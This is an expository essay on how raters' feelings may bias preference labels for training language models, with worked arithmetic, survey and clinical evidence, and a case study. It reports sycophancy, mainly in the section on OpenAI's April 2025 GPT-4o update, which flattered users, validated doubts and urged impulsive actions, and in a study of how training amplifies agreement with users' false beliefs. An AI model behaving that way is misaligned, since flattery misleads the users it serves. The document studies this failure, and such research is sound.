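Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a short calculation to answer anyone who accepts that some raters are sometimes upset but doubts that this matters among hundreds of thousands of labels. They write about rater-state bias, a systematic shift in labels caused by raters' condition while they work, but the arithmetic is the same for any feeling that pushes labels in one direction.

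Take two sound replies to someone whose father has died. One offers comfort throughout, and the other offers a little comfort and then suggests a bereavement group. Suppose that raters who are not under strain choose the comforting reply half the time, and write this probability as $p_0$. A fraction $f$ of the labels come from strained raters, whose probability of choosing it is higher by $\delta$. The average over all labels is then

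$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If a fifth of the labels come from strained raters ($f = 0.2$), who choose the comforting reply 65 per cent of the time instead of 50 ($\delta = 0.15$), the overall preference for the comforting reply rises by $0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.03$, from 50 to 53 per cent.

The reward model turns this percentage into a difference between scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score difference that reproduces a given probability is the logarithm of the odds, so the difference changes by

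$$\Delta r = \log\frac{\bar{p}}{1-\bar{p}} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

The logarithm of the odds is zero at 50 per cent and about 0.12 at 53 per cent, where the odds are 53 to 47. The reward model therefore scores the comforting reply about 0.12 points above the other, although unstrained raters like them equally. This assumes that the model fits the pair exactly, whereas a real one spreads its errors over many pairs.

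Training then favours the higher-scoring reply. How strongly it does so depends on the price of moving away from the initial model, which is $\beta$ in the training objective given earlier and $\lambda$ in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's notation. For an ideally trained model, the shift multiplies the odds of the comforting reply relative to the other by

$$e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$$

If $\lambda$ were 0.1, the factor would be $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3. A model that would otherwise give the two replies equally often would give the comforting one about 77 per cent of the time. If $\lambda$ were 1, the factor would be only 1.13, and the share would rise to only 53 per cent.

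The same exponential also magnifies real differences in quality. Suppose raters prefer a correct answer to a wrong one 73 per cent of the time, which corresponds to one point of reward. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 22,000, and a shift of 0.12 points in the other direction would make no practical difference. A small emotional bias is therefore most likely to change a model's behaviour when raters see little other difference between two answers. This could plausibly happen with the tone or length of reassurance, but not with plain factual errors unless most raters miss them.

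These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured $f$ or $\delta$ in the preference data behind a real model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the size of the effect as unknown. The calculation shows only that a dataset's size alone would not protect it from this bias.

### Why more raters do not remove a shared shift

Averaging cancels out individual differences in mood between raters, but not a shift that most raters share. In the example, the true average is 53 per cent however many people the developer hires. With 1,000 independent labels on this one comparison, the typical sampling error is about 1.6 percentage points. With 100,000 it falls to about 0.16, which makes the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

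Integral feelings, which the answer itself causes, could plausibly shift raters' labels in the same direction because everyone reads the same answer. A curt reply stings most readers a little, whatever their mood. Incidental feelings, which come from something other than the answer, would need a common cause to produce a shared shift, such as a vendor's workload or a run of disturbing material.

Correlation between raters is a separate problem. If people in the same office resemble one another in their judgements, 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 strangers would. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey statistics, the Kish design effect:

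$$D = 1 + (n-1)\rho$$

Here $n$ is the number of raters in each group, and $\rho$ measures how alike raters in the same group are, from 0 (no more alike than raters from different groups) to 1 (identical). With groups of 200 and $\rho = 0.1$, $D$ is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The typical sampling error grows from 1.6 percentage points to about 7.

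Correlation doesn't change the expected shift of 3 points, but it makes the shift hard to detect because the error is now 7 points. Adding more offices will average out good and bad weeks that are particular to each office, but it won't remove a shift that arises because the work itself distresses people everywhere. No one has measured $\rho$ among RLHF annotators, and the value of 0.1 is also illustrative.

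The usual quality checks can miss a bias that raters share. High agreement between raters may mean only that they react alike. Developers also test a reward model by checking whether it predicts labels held out of training. If the same raters supplied those labels, a reward model that has learned their bias will do better on the test than one that has not.

### How training amplifies agreement with the user

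A related bias has received a fuller mathematical treatment. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study answers that endorse a user's false belief. They prove that training increases such answers when, among the initial model's own outputs, agreeing with the user goes together with high reward. When training pressure is weak, the rule takes a simple form:

$$\text{change in the share of agreeing answers} \approx \frac{p(1-p)\,G}{\lambda}$$

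Here $p$ is the share of answers that already agree with the false belief, and $G$ is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. With $G = 0.12$ and $\lambda = 1$, a model that agrees 20 per cent of the time would come to agree about 22 per cent of the time. A model that agrees 1 per cent of the time would barely change, because training would have few agreeing answers to reward. Under strong pressure, the average rewards no longer reliably predict the result, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can dominate it.

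Shapira and colleagues trace the gap $G$ back to the labels. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes raters' choices correctly, agreeing answers get more reward on average than correcting answers exactly when the average log-odds of raters preferring them are positive. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still get less reward on average. Suppose 55 per cent of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, and only 5 per cent do in the tenth. The log-odds are 0.2 for each of the nine pairs and −2.9 for the tenth, so the average is slightly negative and correcting answers get more reward. This means a mild emotional preference for agreement can not show up in the reward model if raters firmly reject the agreeing answer in the worst cases.

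Shapira and colleagues also tested existing reward models. They added a mistaken suggestion or challenge from the user to factual questions, then generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the model wrote more answers per prompt, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less so on the others.

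This is good evidence for the later steps of the argument, in which a tilt in the reward changes behaviour, but weaker evidence about feelings. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour an answer that feels more supportive of the user, but also that raters who share the user's misconception may choose the answer they believe. They conjecture that shared misconceptions would affect labels most often when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, so comparing those labels with independent raters' labels would help to separate the two explanations.

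### Five predictions about rater-state bias

Unlike sycophancy, rater-state bias does not require a user with a belief to endorse, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect it to take a different form. They propose that raters under lasting strain come to prefer answers that acknowledge emotion immediately, validate it without conditions, mirror it and delay practical advice. They call this pattern "survival level emotional authenticity" and derive five predictions from it.

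| Prediction | What a test would need |
|---|---|
| The longer raters have been exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation. | Companies' records of individual raters |
| The pattern is strongest in models' answers about trauma and loneliness, and weakest in answers to neutral questions. | Publicly available models |
| Models trained by different groups of raters under different conditions differ most on trauma and least on neutral questions. | Models whose raters are known to have worked under different conditions |
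| On distressing prompts, affected models offer more validation for each practical suggestion. | The same |
| On borderline prompts, such as mentions of suicide, affected models engage supportively more often and give fewer stock refusals. | The same |

Much of this can be counted. For the fourth prediction, they add one to the number of validating sentences, add one to the number of sentences that redirect the user towards help, and divide the first total by the second. An answer with four validating sentences and one redirecting sentence scores 5/2, or 2.5.

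Only the first prediction is directly about raters. The others are about what models write, and deliberately training a model to comfort distressed users would produce much the same pattern. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge this, and add that system prompts, voice features and users' own projections could also explain differences between models.

Their predictions also differ from what the clinical work implies. Anxious patients saw danger across topics, most noticeably where there was none, so strained raters who reasoned like them should mark more harmless outputs as harmful, including neutral ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk instead expect little change on neutral questions, and more supportive engagement where a cautious rater might want a refusal. Both could be true, since a person can be quicker to see danger and also more drawn to comfort. But evidence for one prediction would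 not confirm the other, and the clinical account could still be right if the second prediction failed.

Whether preference raters work under strain is uncertain. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where journalists and researchers have documented violent material, high quotas, low pay and little support. Strain could affect preference labels if the same workers move between the two kinds of task, or if the prompts in preference tasks are themselves about abuse or self-harm. If strain carries over from safety work, labels should change some time after a spell of that work. If it comes from the prompts, labels should drift within a session as distressing prompts accumulate. If labels stay stable after researchers account for topic, model version and changes in the instructions, the hypothesis that strain affects them loses support.

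Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have planned a pilot study but report no results. It would put 200 prompts to three successive versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model, and compare the answers. The pilot can show whether their measures work, but not whether raters' feelings caused any difference, partly because another AI model, GPT-4o, supplied the preference ratings for the second version. If GPT-4o's answers have the pattern, its ratings may pass it on to a model that no strained person rated. To test the cause, researchers would need raters' histories or an experiment that puts some raters under stress. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say such an experiment would require ethical review because it could retraumatise those raters.

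## The view that raters' feelings are evidence

The bias view holds that a feeling that changes a label makes the label less accurate. The evidence view starts from the fact that accuracy depends on what the developer wanted to know. If the developer asks which of two condolence messages is more comforting, a rater who picks the one that comforted her more has answered the question. She hasn't inferred anything further from her feeling, so she hasn't committed the feeling-as-proof fallacy.

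### Questions that ask about the reaction

Questions of this kind include whether a joke is funny, whether a remark is offensive and whether a paragraph is pleasant to read. Microsoft's AI red team also has to answer some of them. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) give "do these outputs make me feel uncomfortable?" as an example of a safety question that requires emotional intelligence, and argue that automated tools can't replace people in answering it.

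A developer usually wants to know how users will react, though, and one rater's reaction is a sample of one. A message that comforts a 25-year-old rater may grate on an 80-year-old widower. Adding raters helps, provided they resemble the users. Incidental feelings remain a problem even when the question is about feelings, because a rater still shaken by an earlier item may find every condolence message hollow.

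Many people choose AI models partly by such reactions. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers about "vibe-testing", or trying a model on one's own tasks and judging how it does. They found that 82 per cent had done it, and 86 per cent had used a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When asked how they judged outputs, 92 per cent chose correctness, 59 per cent clarity and 41 per cent fit with their way of working. Clarity and fit depend on the reader, so a reader's reaction is a sensible way to measure them. The volunteers came from social media and nearly all used AI daily, so the percentages don't describe users in general. A benchmark score may also be right even when the model feels worse than the score suggests.

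### A feeling as a reason to believe something else

Most rating questions ask about more than the rater's reaction, such as whether an answer is harmful, honest or good. Some philosophers think feelings can help answer these questions too. *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience* defends epistemic perceptualism, the view that emotions involve a perception of value and can therefore be reasons for beliefs about value. On this view, emotions work like eyesight. Seeing a red cup gives me a reason to believe it is red, without further argument, but I should drop the belief if I learn that a red lamp is lighting the cup. Similarly, unease at a gushing reply would give a rater some reason to think the reply is bad, until she learns that the unease had another cause.

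But an emotion can support only the belief that matches it, so this theory doesn't help the rater who preferred the kind answer about the sales slide.

The standard objection is that people can always be asked to justify an emotion, which isn't true of seeing. "I can see it" is a good answer to why I believe a cup is red, but "I just do" is a poor answer to why I fear a dog. I should point to its bared teeth, which are already a reason to think the dog dangerous, so the fear seems to add nothing. By the same argument, a rater who calls a reply manipulative should be able to point to the manipulative sentence, and the label should rest on that sentence.

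People can react to a cue before they can name it, however. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Researchers took them through specific cases and drew up a list of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Even if the cues justified the nurses' belief and their unease did not, that unease was the only access anyone had to some of the cues until the researchers made their list. A developer is in the same position when a model has a fault that no existing test measures.

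### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

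Before the release, OpenAI ran its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

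Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company then had to decide whether to hold back a model with good results because of subjective impressions alone. It released the model, citing the positive response from users who had tried it.

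The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and concluded that the testers had noticed something its other measures missed.

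OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests to the release process, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Its earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's account, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests outweigh the vibe checks.

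Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later gave a somewhat different account in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too inclined to prolong conversations and validate users, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts may be compatible, since a discussion on Slack is not a formal flag. If OpenAI's version is complete, the testers resembled the nurses, who sensed a fault before they could name it. But if the Times is right, at least some staff had already described the fault and the company overruled an ordinary expert judgement, so the episode would be weaker support for the view that feelings are evidence.

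In either version there were feelings on both sides, because the users' approval was a feeling too. A thumbs-up accurately showed whether the user liked the reply, but OpenAI used it to help judge whether the new model was better for users, and there it was misleading. The A/B test was also a weak check on the new reward signal, because a model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them.

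Length of exposure may explain some of the disagreement. Flattery that is pleasant in one reply becomes tiresome over a week, and the testers had spent a long time with the model. After the release, many of ChatGPT's most vocal users complained about the flattery almost immediately.

This is one case, and people remember it because the unease turned out to be justified. OpenAI's account gives no figure for how often testers felt uneasy about updates that proved harmless. The testers may also have missed a similar fault a month earlier. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries include among the updates that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called "too sycophant-y and annoying". Neither account mentions a tester objecting to that version before release.

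### How far one tester's unease should move a developer

Those missing figures determine how much a tester's unease is worth. Bayes' rule gives the calculation, and it is simplest in terms of odds. Odds compare the probability that a model has a fault with the probability that it is sound, so a 10 per cent chance of a fault means odds of 1 to 9. The rule is

$$\frac{P(F \mid U)}{P(S \mid U)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(U \mid F)}{P(U \mid S)}$$

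where $F$ means that the model is faulty, $S$ that it is sound, and $U$ that the tester feels uneasy. The vertical bar means "given". The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the tester is uneasy about faulty models with how often the same tester is uneasy about sound ones.

Suppose a tester feels uneasy about 60 per cent of faulty models and 20 per cent of sound ones, a likelihood ratio of 60/20, or 3. If one model in ten has a fault, this tester's unease raises the odds of a fault from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25 per cent. The odds triple again if a second tester with the same record, reacting independently, also feels uneasy. A more nervous tester who feels uneasy about 60 per cent of faulty models and 55 per cent of sound ones detects just as many faults, but the likelihood ratio is only 1.09.

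| What the developer hears | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a fault | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One tester is uneasy | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Two independent testers are uneasy | 3 × 3 = 9 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| One is uneasy, the other calm | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 to 9 | 14% |
| Only the nervous tester is uneasy | 1.09 | 1.09 to 9 | 11% |

The tester reacts calmly to 40 per cent of faulty models and 80 per cent of sound ones, which gives the 0.5 in the fourth row. Calm is therefore also evidence, though weaker here than unease.

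Unease would prove that a model is faulty only if the tester never felt it about a sound one. The anxious patient reasons as if this were true. The opposite mistake is to ignore unease because it isn't proof. Suppose that releasing a faulty model does five times as much damage as delaying a sound one. The developer should then delay whenever the probability of a fault exceeds one in six. One tester's unease is enough to justify the delay, even though the model is probably fine, but the nervous tester's unease is not.

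Independence matters because testers talk to each other. If the second tester is uneasy only because the first one was, the probability stays at 25 per cent. The same holds if both are reacting to something irrelevant, such as an unfamiliar style.

The rule also applies to users' approval. Suppose that 80 per cent of sound updates do well in an A/B test and, because people like flattery, 90 per cent of sycophantic ones do. A good result then has a likelihood ratio of 90/80 in favour of sycophancy, which raises the probability that the update is sycophantic from 10 to about 11 per cent. These percentages are invented, but with any similar numbers a good A/B result is no reassurance about sycophancy, even if it is strong evidence about the model's other qualities.

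### How well doctors' gut feelings predict illness

Medical researchers have measured these rates for doctors. Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, asked 155 Spanish general practitioners to record their gut feelings about 1,487 patients, and later checked the medical records. Within two months, 4.6 per cent of the patients they could follow up had a new diagnosis of cancer or another serious disease. The doctors had felt alarm about 59 per cent of those patients and about 21 per cent of the others, which is close to the first tester's rates above. The likelihood ratio was 2.8, so alarm raised the probability of serious disease from 4.6 per cent to about 12 per cent.

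Alarmed doctors also ordered more tests and referrals, which may have uncovered disease that would otherwise have been recorded later. Similarly, an uneasy tester could probe the model harder and so find more faults.

A gut feeling can be strong evidence of a rare problem and still be wrong nearly every time. *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) covers 3,369 Belgian children whose illness had seemed minor on clinical assessment. Six of them later went to hospital with a serious infection. Doctors had felt that something was wrong in two of those six cases, and in 44 of the rest. The feeling was thus 25.5 times as likely when a child had a serious infection as when a child did not, although with so few serious cases the true ratio could lie anywhere from about 8 to 82. But only 2 of the 46 alarms were correct, because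 serious infection was so rare. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend that doctors who have such a feeling always carry out a full examination, seek advice from a more experienced colleague, and tell the parents what to watch for.

*What gives rise to clinician gut feeling* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018), a much larger English study, followed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections. Clinicians who felt that something was wrong prescribed more antibiotics and referred more children to hospital. But after the researchers adjusted for other factors, the feeling did not predict which children would get worse or need admission. It was probably a summary of signs the clinicians had already recorded, such as crackles in the chest, though the extra treatment may also have prevented some bad outcomes. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a study in an emergency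 department, found that alarm alone did not significantly predict serious bacterial infection, while a sense of reassurance helped to rule it out.

For AI testing, the English result suggests comparing testers' unease with the evaluations a developer already runs. Unease is redundant when it only repeats a bad score, and most valuable when it concerns a fault that the evaluations don't cover. OpenAI's evaluations, for example, didn't cover sycophancy.

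Experience seems to make gut feelings more accurate in some settings but not in others. In *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues (2020) pooled four studies and found that the odds of cancer were about four times higher when a GP had recorded a gut feeling. They also cite a Dutch study of patients referred on a gut feeling, in which cancer was confirmed in 43 per cent of those whose GP had more than 15 years' experience, against 26 per cent for less experienced GPs. In the Belgian study, by contrast, experienced doctors' gut feelings were no more accurate than their juniors'.

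### Whether raters and red-teamers can acquire such intuitions

Kahneman spent much of his career studying how intuition fails and Klein studied experts whose intuition works, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must contain stable links between cues and outcomes, and the person must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and the care of sick infants meet the first condition fairly well, while predicting the prices of individual shares does not. A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold, because a wrong intuition can feel the same as a right one.

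Red-teamers who attack a model's security are in a good position to learn, because a tester who suspects that an attack will work can try it and find out within minutes. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that traditional security flaws are usually reproducible and easy to grade for severity. With harmful content, the tester may not know how often a prompt will produce the same reply, or why it produced that reply, and people disagree about what counts as harm. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that the field has no agreed criteria for assessment, and that most red-teamers employed by companies have limited knowledge of linguistic, cultural, legal or ethical matters.

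Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for people who are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, which they consider normal. A red-teamer who has made a hundred successful attacks may be right to trust a hunch that a safeguard is about to fail but not a hunch that a reply would harm a depressed teenager, even though both may feel equally certain.

Preference annotators get worse feedback, because few of them can find out whether the answer they chose helped anyone. Any feedback they do get is likely to be about whether they followed the instructions or agreed with other annotators, which teaches them to predict the group's verdict. Feedback can even mislead them. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues,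 and since he didn't wash his hands, he infected them. Something similar could happen in training. If annotators prefer flattering answers, the next model produces more of them, annotators like its answers better, and people conclude that the labels were good.

Annotators bring skills from outside the job. Anyone can hear tiredness in a familiar voice on the phone, as Kahneman and Klein point out, and most adults have had decades of practice with insincere praise. This experience is a reason to take seriously a rater's sense that a reply is fawning, but it is weaker support for judgements about models, whose manner may be a poor guide to their reliability. Experienced testers can also be charmed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that outside red-teamers who tried an early version of ChatGPT's humanlike voice mode thanked it more often and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended.

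OpenAI's vibe-checkers fall somewhere in between. They know how the company wants its models to behave, and they had worked with earlier versions, so they could notice unusual behavior. But an improved model also behaves differently, so a feeling that a model is "off" is hard to interpret. They also had few chances to learn from results, because OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and they could learn about only one model from each release.

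OpenAI's new policy may make this learning harder. When testers' unease blocks a launch, nobody finds out whether users would have been fine with the model, so false alarms go undetected and the testers seem more accurate than they are. To estimate the likelihood ratio, a developer would have to record each tester's reaction before any results come in, then give some of the doubtful models to a small group of volunteers for long enough to see whether the flattery starts to annoy them.

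## The view that the rating question is at fault

On both the bias view and the evidence view, a rater has a judgement about an output, and a feeling either distorts or informs it. People who blame the rating question doubt that raters always have such a judgement. An annotator who has never considered how a chatbot should discuss a celebrity's morals still has to enter a number. She may base it on the length of the reply, a word in it, the item before it or how the reply made her feel. On this view, her feeling affects the label because the question gave her little else to base it on.

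Survey researchers met this problem long before AI. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply this research to preference data, add that the pattern of answers changes dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know". After Converse, psychologists found that people may choose A over B yet score B higher, which suggests that they form the preference while answering.

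Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly annotators hold their choices. Fifty people picked the better of two AI replies and then explained why. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the reply they had rejected as their choice. They did not notice 91 per cent of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a reply about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected one as specific and accurate, although it said Lucifer is a planet.

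The page showed only one reply, so some participants may have had a good reason for their choice and forgotten it. The 91 per cent is also not an error rate for ordinary labels, because annotation platforms don't swap answers. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50, which is a more direct sign of weak preferences.

### Four kinds of response

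Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types by what produced them. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for AI replies. They found 44 cases in which one person rated the same model's identical reply to the same prompt more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

| Type | What lies behind the rating | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
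| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference and answers because the task requires it. | A routine reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100. | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out. | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54. It could seem balanced or evasive. | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the reply or misunderstood the task. | A model merely repeated the user's question, and got 47 and 1. | 4 |
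| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, even if it is still unsettled. | A model agreed that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, and got 63 and 85. | 1 |

Ghafouri and colleagues would have developers handle each type differently, by discarding non-attitudes, eliciting constructed preferences more carefully, repairing the task where it confuses people, and training on genuine preferences. The counts don't show how common each type is, because the search selected only inconsistent ratings and would have missed settled preferences.

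The sorting also depends on the researchers' reading of the content, since they couldn't see what raters were thinking. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because no plausible preference could explain the different scores, but a change of mood could. Someone who is irritable on Monday and cheerful on Thursday might score the same greeting 10 and then 100. The researchers can't tell from the scores alone whether a rater had no opinion or had different incidental feelings each time.

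### What predicts harm ratings in PluriHarms

For harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues used the dataset from *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people in the United States rated 150 prompts that someone might send to an AI assistant. Raters imagined that the assistant gave a helpful and accurate answer, and scored the potential harm from 0 to 100. A question about today's weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and a question about how to traffic children marked the top. Raters were told to use their own values and judgement between those points. A language model had written versions of each prompt at 11 levels of harm, and the researchers deliberately chose many borderline ones.

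The content of the prompts, including the type of harm and the values at stake, mattered most, explaining 27.3 per cent of the variation in ratings. Child harm, self-harm and crime were associated with higher ratings, while psychological and social harm were associated with lower ones after accounting for the other features.

Raters' traits explained only 2.3 per cent of the variation in ratings, or 6.9 per cent when the researchers allowed traits to act in combination. Ratings were higher among people who had seen more abuse online or used social media more, and lower among raters who were more educated, male or liberal. Li and colleagues point out that the design limited what traits could explain, because the prompts differed so much.

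These small percentages reflect raters' traits rather than their feelings, so feelings may still matter. The questionnaire did measure personal distress, a tendency to become upset in tense situations, but the researchers merged it with 20 other psychological measures into three broad factors. They didn't ask raters how they felt while rating. The strong effect of content is also compatible with an effect of feelings, because a prompt about child abuse is both dangerous and upsetting. The lift experiments varied the facts and the feeling separately, but PluriHarms did not.

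The same difficulty arises with offensive language. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed two datasets of social media comments in full and found no rater trait with a clear effect of its own. Of the 22 effects that passed their statistical test, 16 came from features of the text, including hateful words and negative sentiment. In one dataset, hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'. Raters may have counted a slur as a sign of hate speech, or the slur may have upset them and led them to give a higher score.

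### Different answers to the same request

If raters rely on surface cues, rewording a request should change its rating. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for PluriHarms prompts that made the same request in different words, and found three pairs. One rater gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to raise the reactor's power by adjusting boron while suppressing automatic shutdown. Across the three pairs, 16.7 per cent of raters' answers differed by more than 30 points.

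The average moved much further in some pairs than in others, however. In a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22 per cent of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the changes cancelled out and the average moved only from 48.2 to 49.3. In the reactor pair, the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. Raters there tended to shift in the same direction, so adding more raters would not remove the 15-point difference. Perhaps the mention of alarms frightened people. They may also have taken "maximize power output" for an engineer's ordinary aim, in which case the two requests weren't quite equivalent. One researcher judged which requests were equivalent, and three pairs are too few to generalise from.

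Ghafouri and colleagues also wanted to know how inconsistency affects verdicts. Since PluriHarms raters saw each prompt only once, the researchers compared ratings within themes such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater $a$ and theme $t$ they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{average variance of random sets of } a\text{'s ratings}}$$

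where the random sets contain as many prompts as the theme does. A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most raters averaged below 1. When the researchers split the raters at the median, the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer couldn't screen such people out with a questionnaire.

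The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, although the abstract describes them as the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters. Removing either half would move the overall average by only about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

A similar problem affects the headline result, that filtering flips the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the consistent half of raters, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure apparently adds these together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7 per cent. Filtering out only the inconsistent raters would then flip 17 prompts, or 11 per cent. Even that share is probably higher than it would be in ordinary data, because PluriHarms has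 many borderline prompts, which flip easily.

A more serious problem is that careful rating can produce a high ratio. Suppose a theme contains five prompts about self-harm, ranging from a harmless question to a dangerous request. One rater finds the whole subject alarming and gives 80, 85, 80, 85 and 90. Another judges each prompt by its content and gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The variances are 14 and 800. If random sets of each rater's scores have an average variance of 800, the first rater's ratio is 0.02, which would be classed as a stable preference, and the second's is 1, which would be classed as random rating.

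The alarmed rater also gives higher scores on average, which is the pattern Ghafouri and colleagues found. Their result may therefore partly reflect raters who react to a prompt's topic and overlook the request itself. If so, selecting only "consistent" raters would keep the people most like the anxious patients. Testing this would require recording raters' feelings, or at least showing each rater the same prompts twice.

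### Asking for a reaction or for a rule

A developer who accepts that the question is at fault has to decide what to ask instead. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of guidelines. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators give their own views, so the labels work like survey answers. Under prescriptive guidelines, they all apply one rule, such as a company's content policy. Many datasets don't clearly follow either approach, so nobody can tell whether a disagreement between annotators reflects different values or a mistake.

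Röttger and colleagues gave 200 tweets to three groups of 20 annotators. The first group was asked whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful. The second had to disregard their feelings and apply detailed criteria for hate speech. The third had only a short definition of hate speech. The researchers measured agreement within each group using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 for complete agreement. It was 0.20 in the first group, 0.78 in the second and 0.15 in the third. The short definition evidently did little to stop annotators from relying on their own views.

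Detailed criteria probably account for most of the improvement, but the second group was also the only one told to disregard its feelings. The experiment therefore can't show how much that instruction contributed, or whether annotators managed to follow it.

Under descriptive guidelines, a rater's integral feeling about a tweet is part of the answer. Discarding that feeling, or reducing varied reactions to a single majority label, would lose information the guidelines are meant to collect. The earlier cautions about incidental feelings and unrepresentative raters still apply.

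Under prescriptive guidelines, a feeling can prompt an annotator to look again, but the label should depend on the rule. If the rule bans insults based on religion, a tweet that insults nobody's religion passes, even if the annotator finds it unpleasant. When annotators disagree, either someone has misapplied the rule or the rule needs rewriting.

PluriHarms asked raters to use their own values, so the dataset is largely descriptive. A permissive rater in it hasn't broken any rule, so using only the consistent half's verdict instead of everyone's changes whose opinion counts without necessarily correcting an error.

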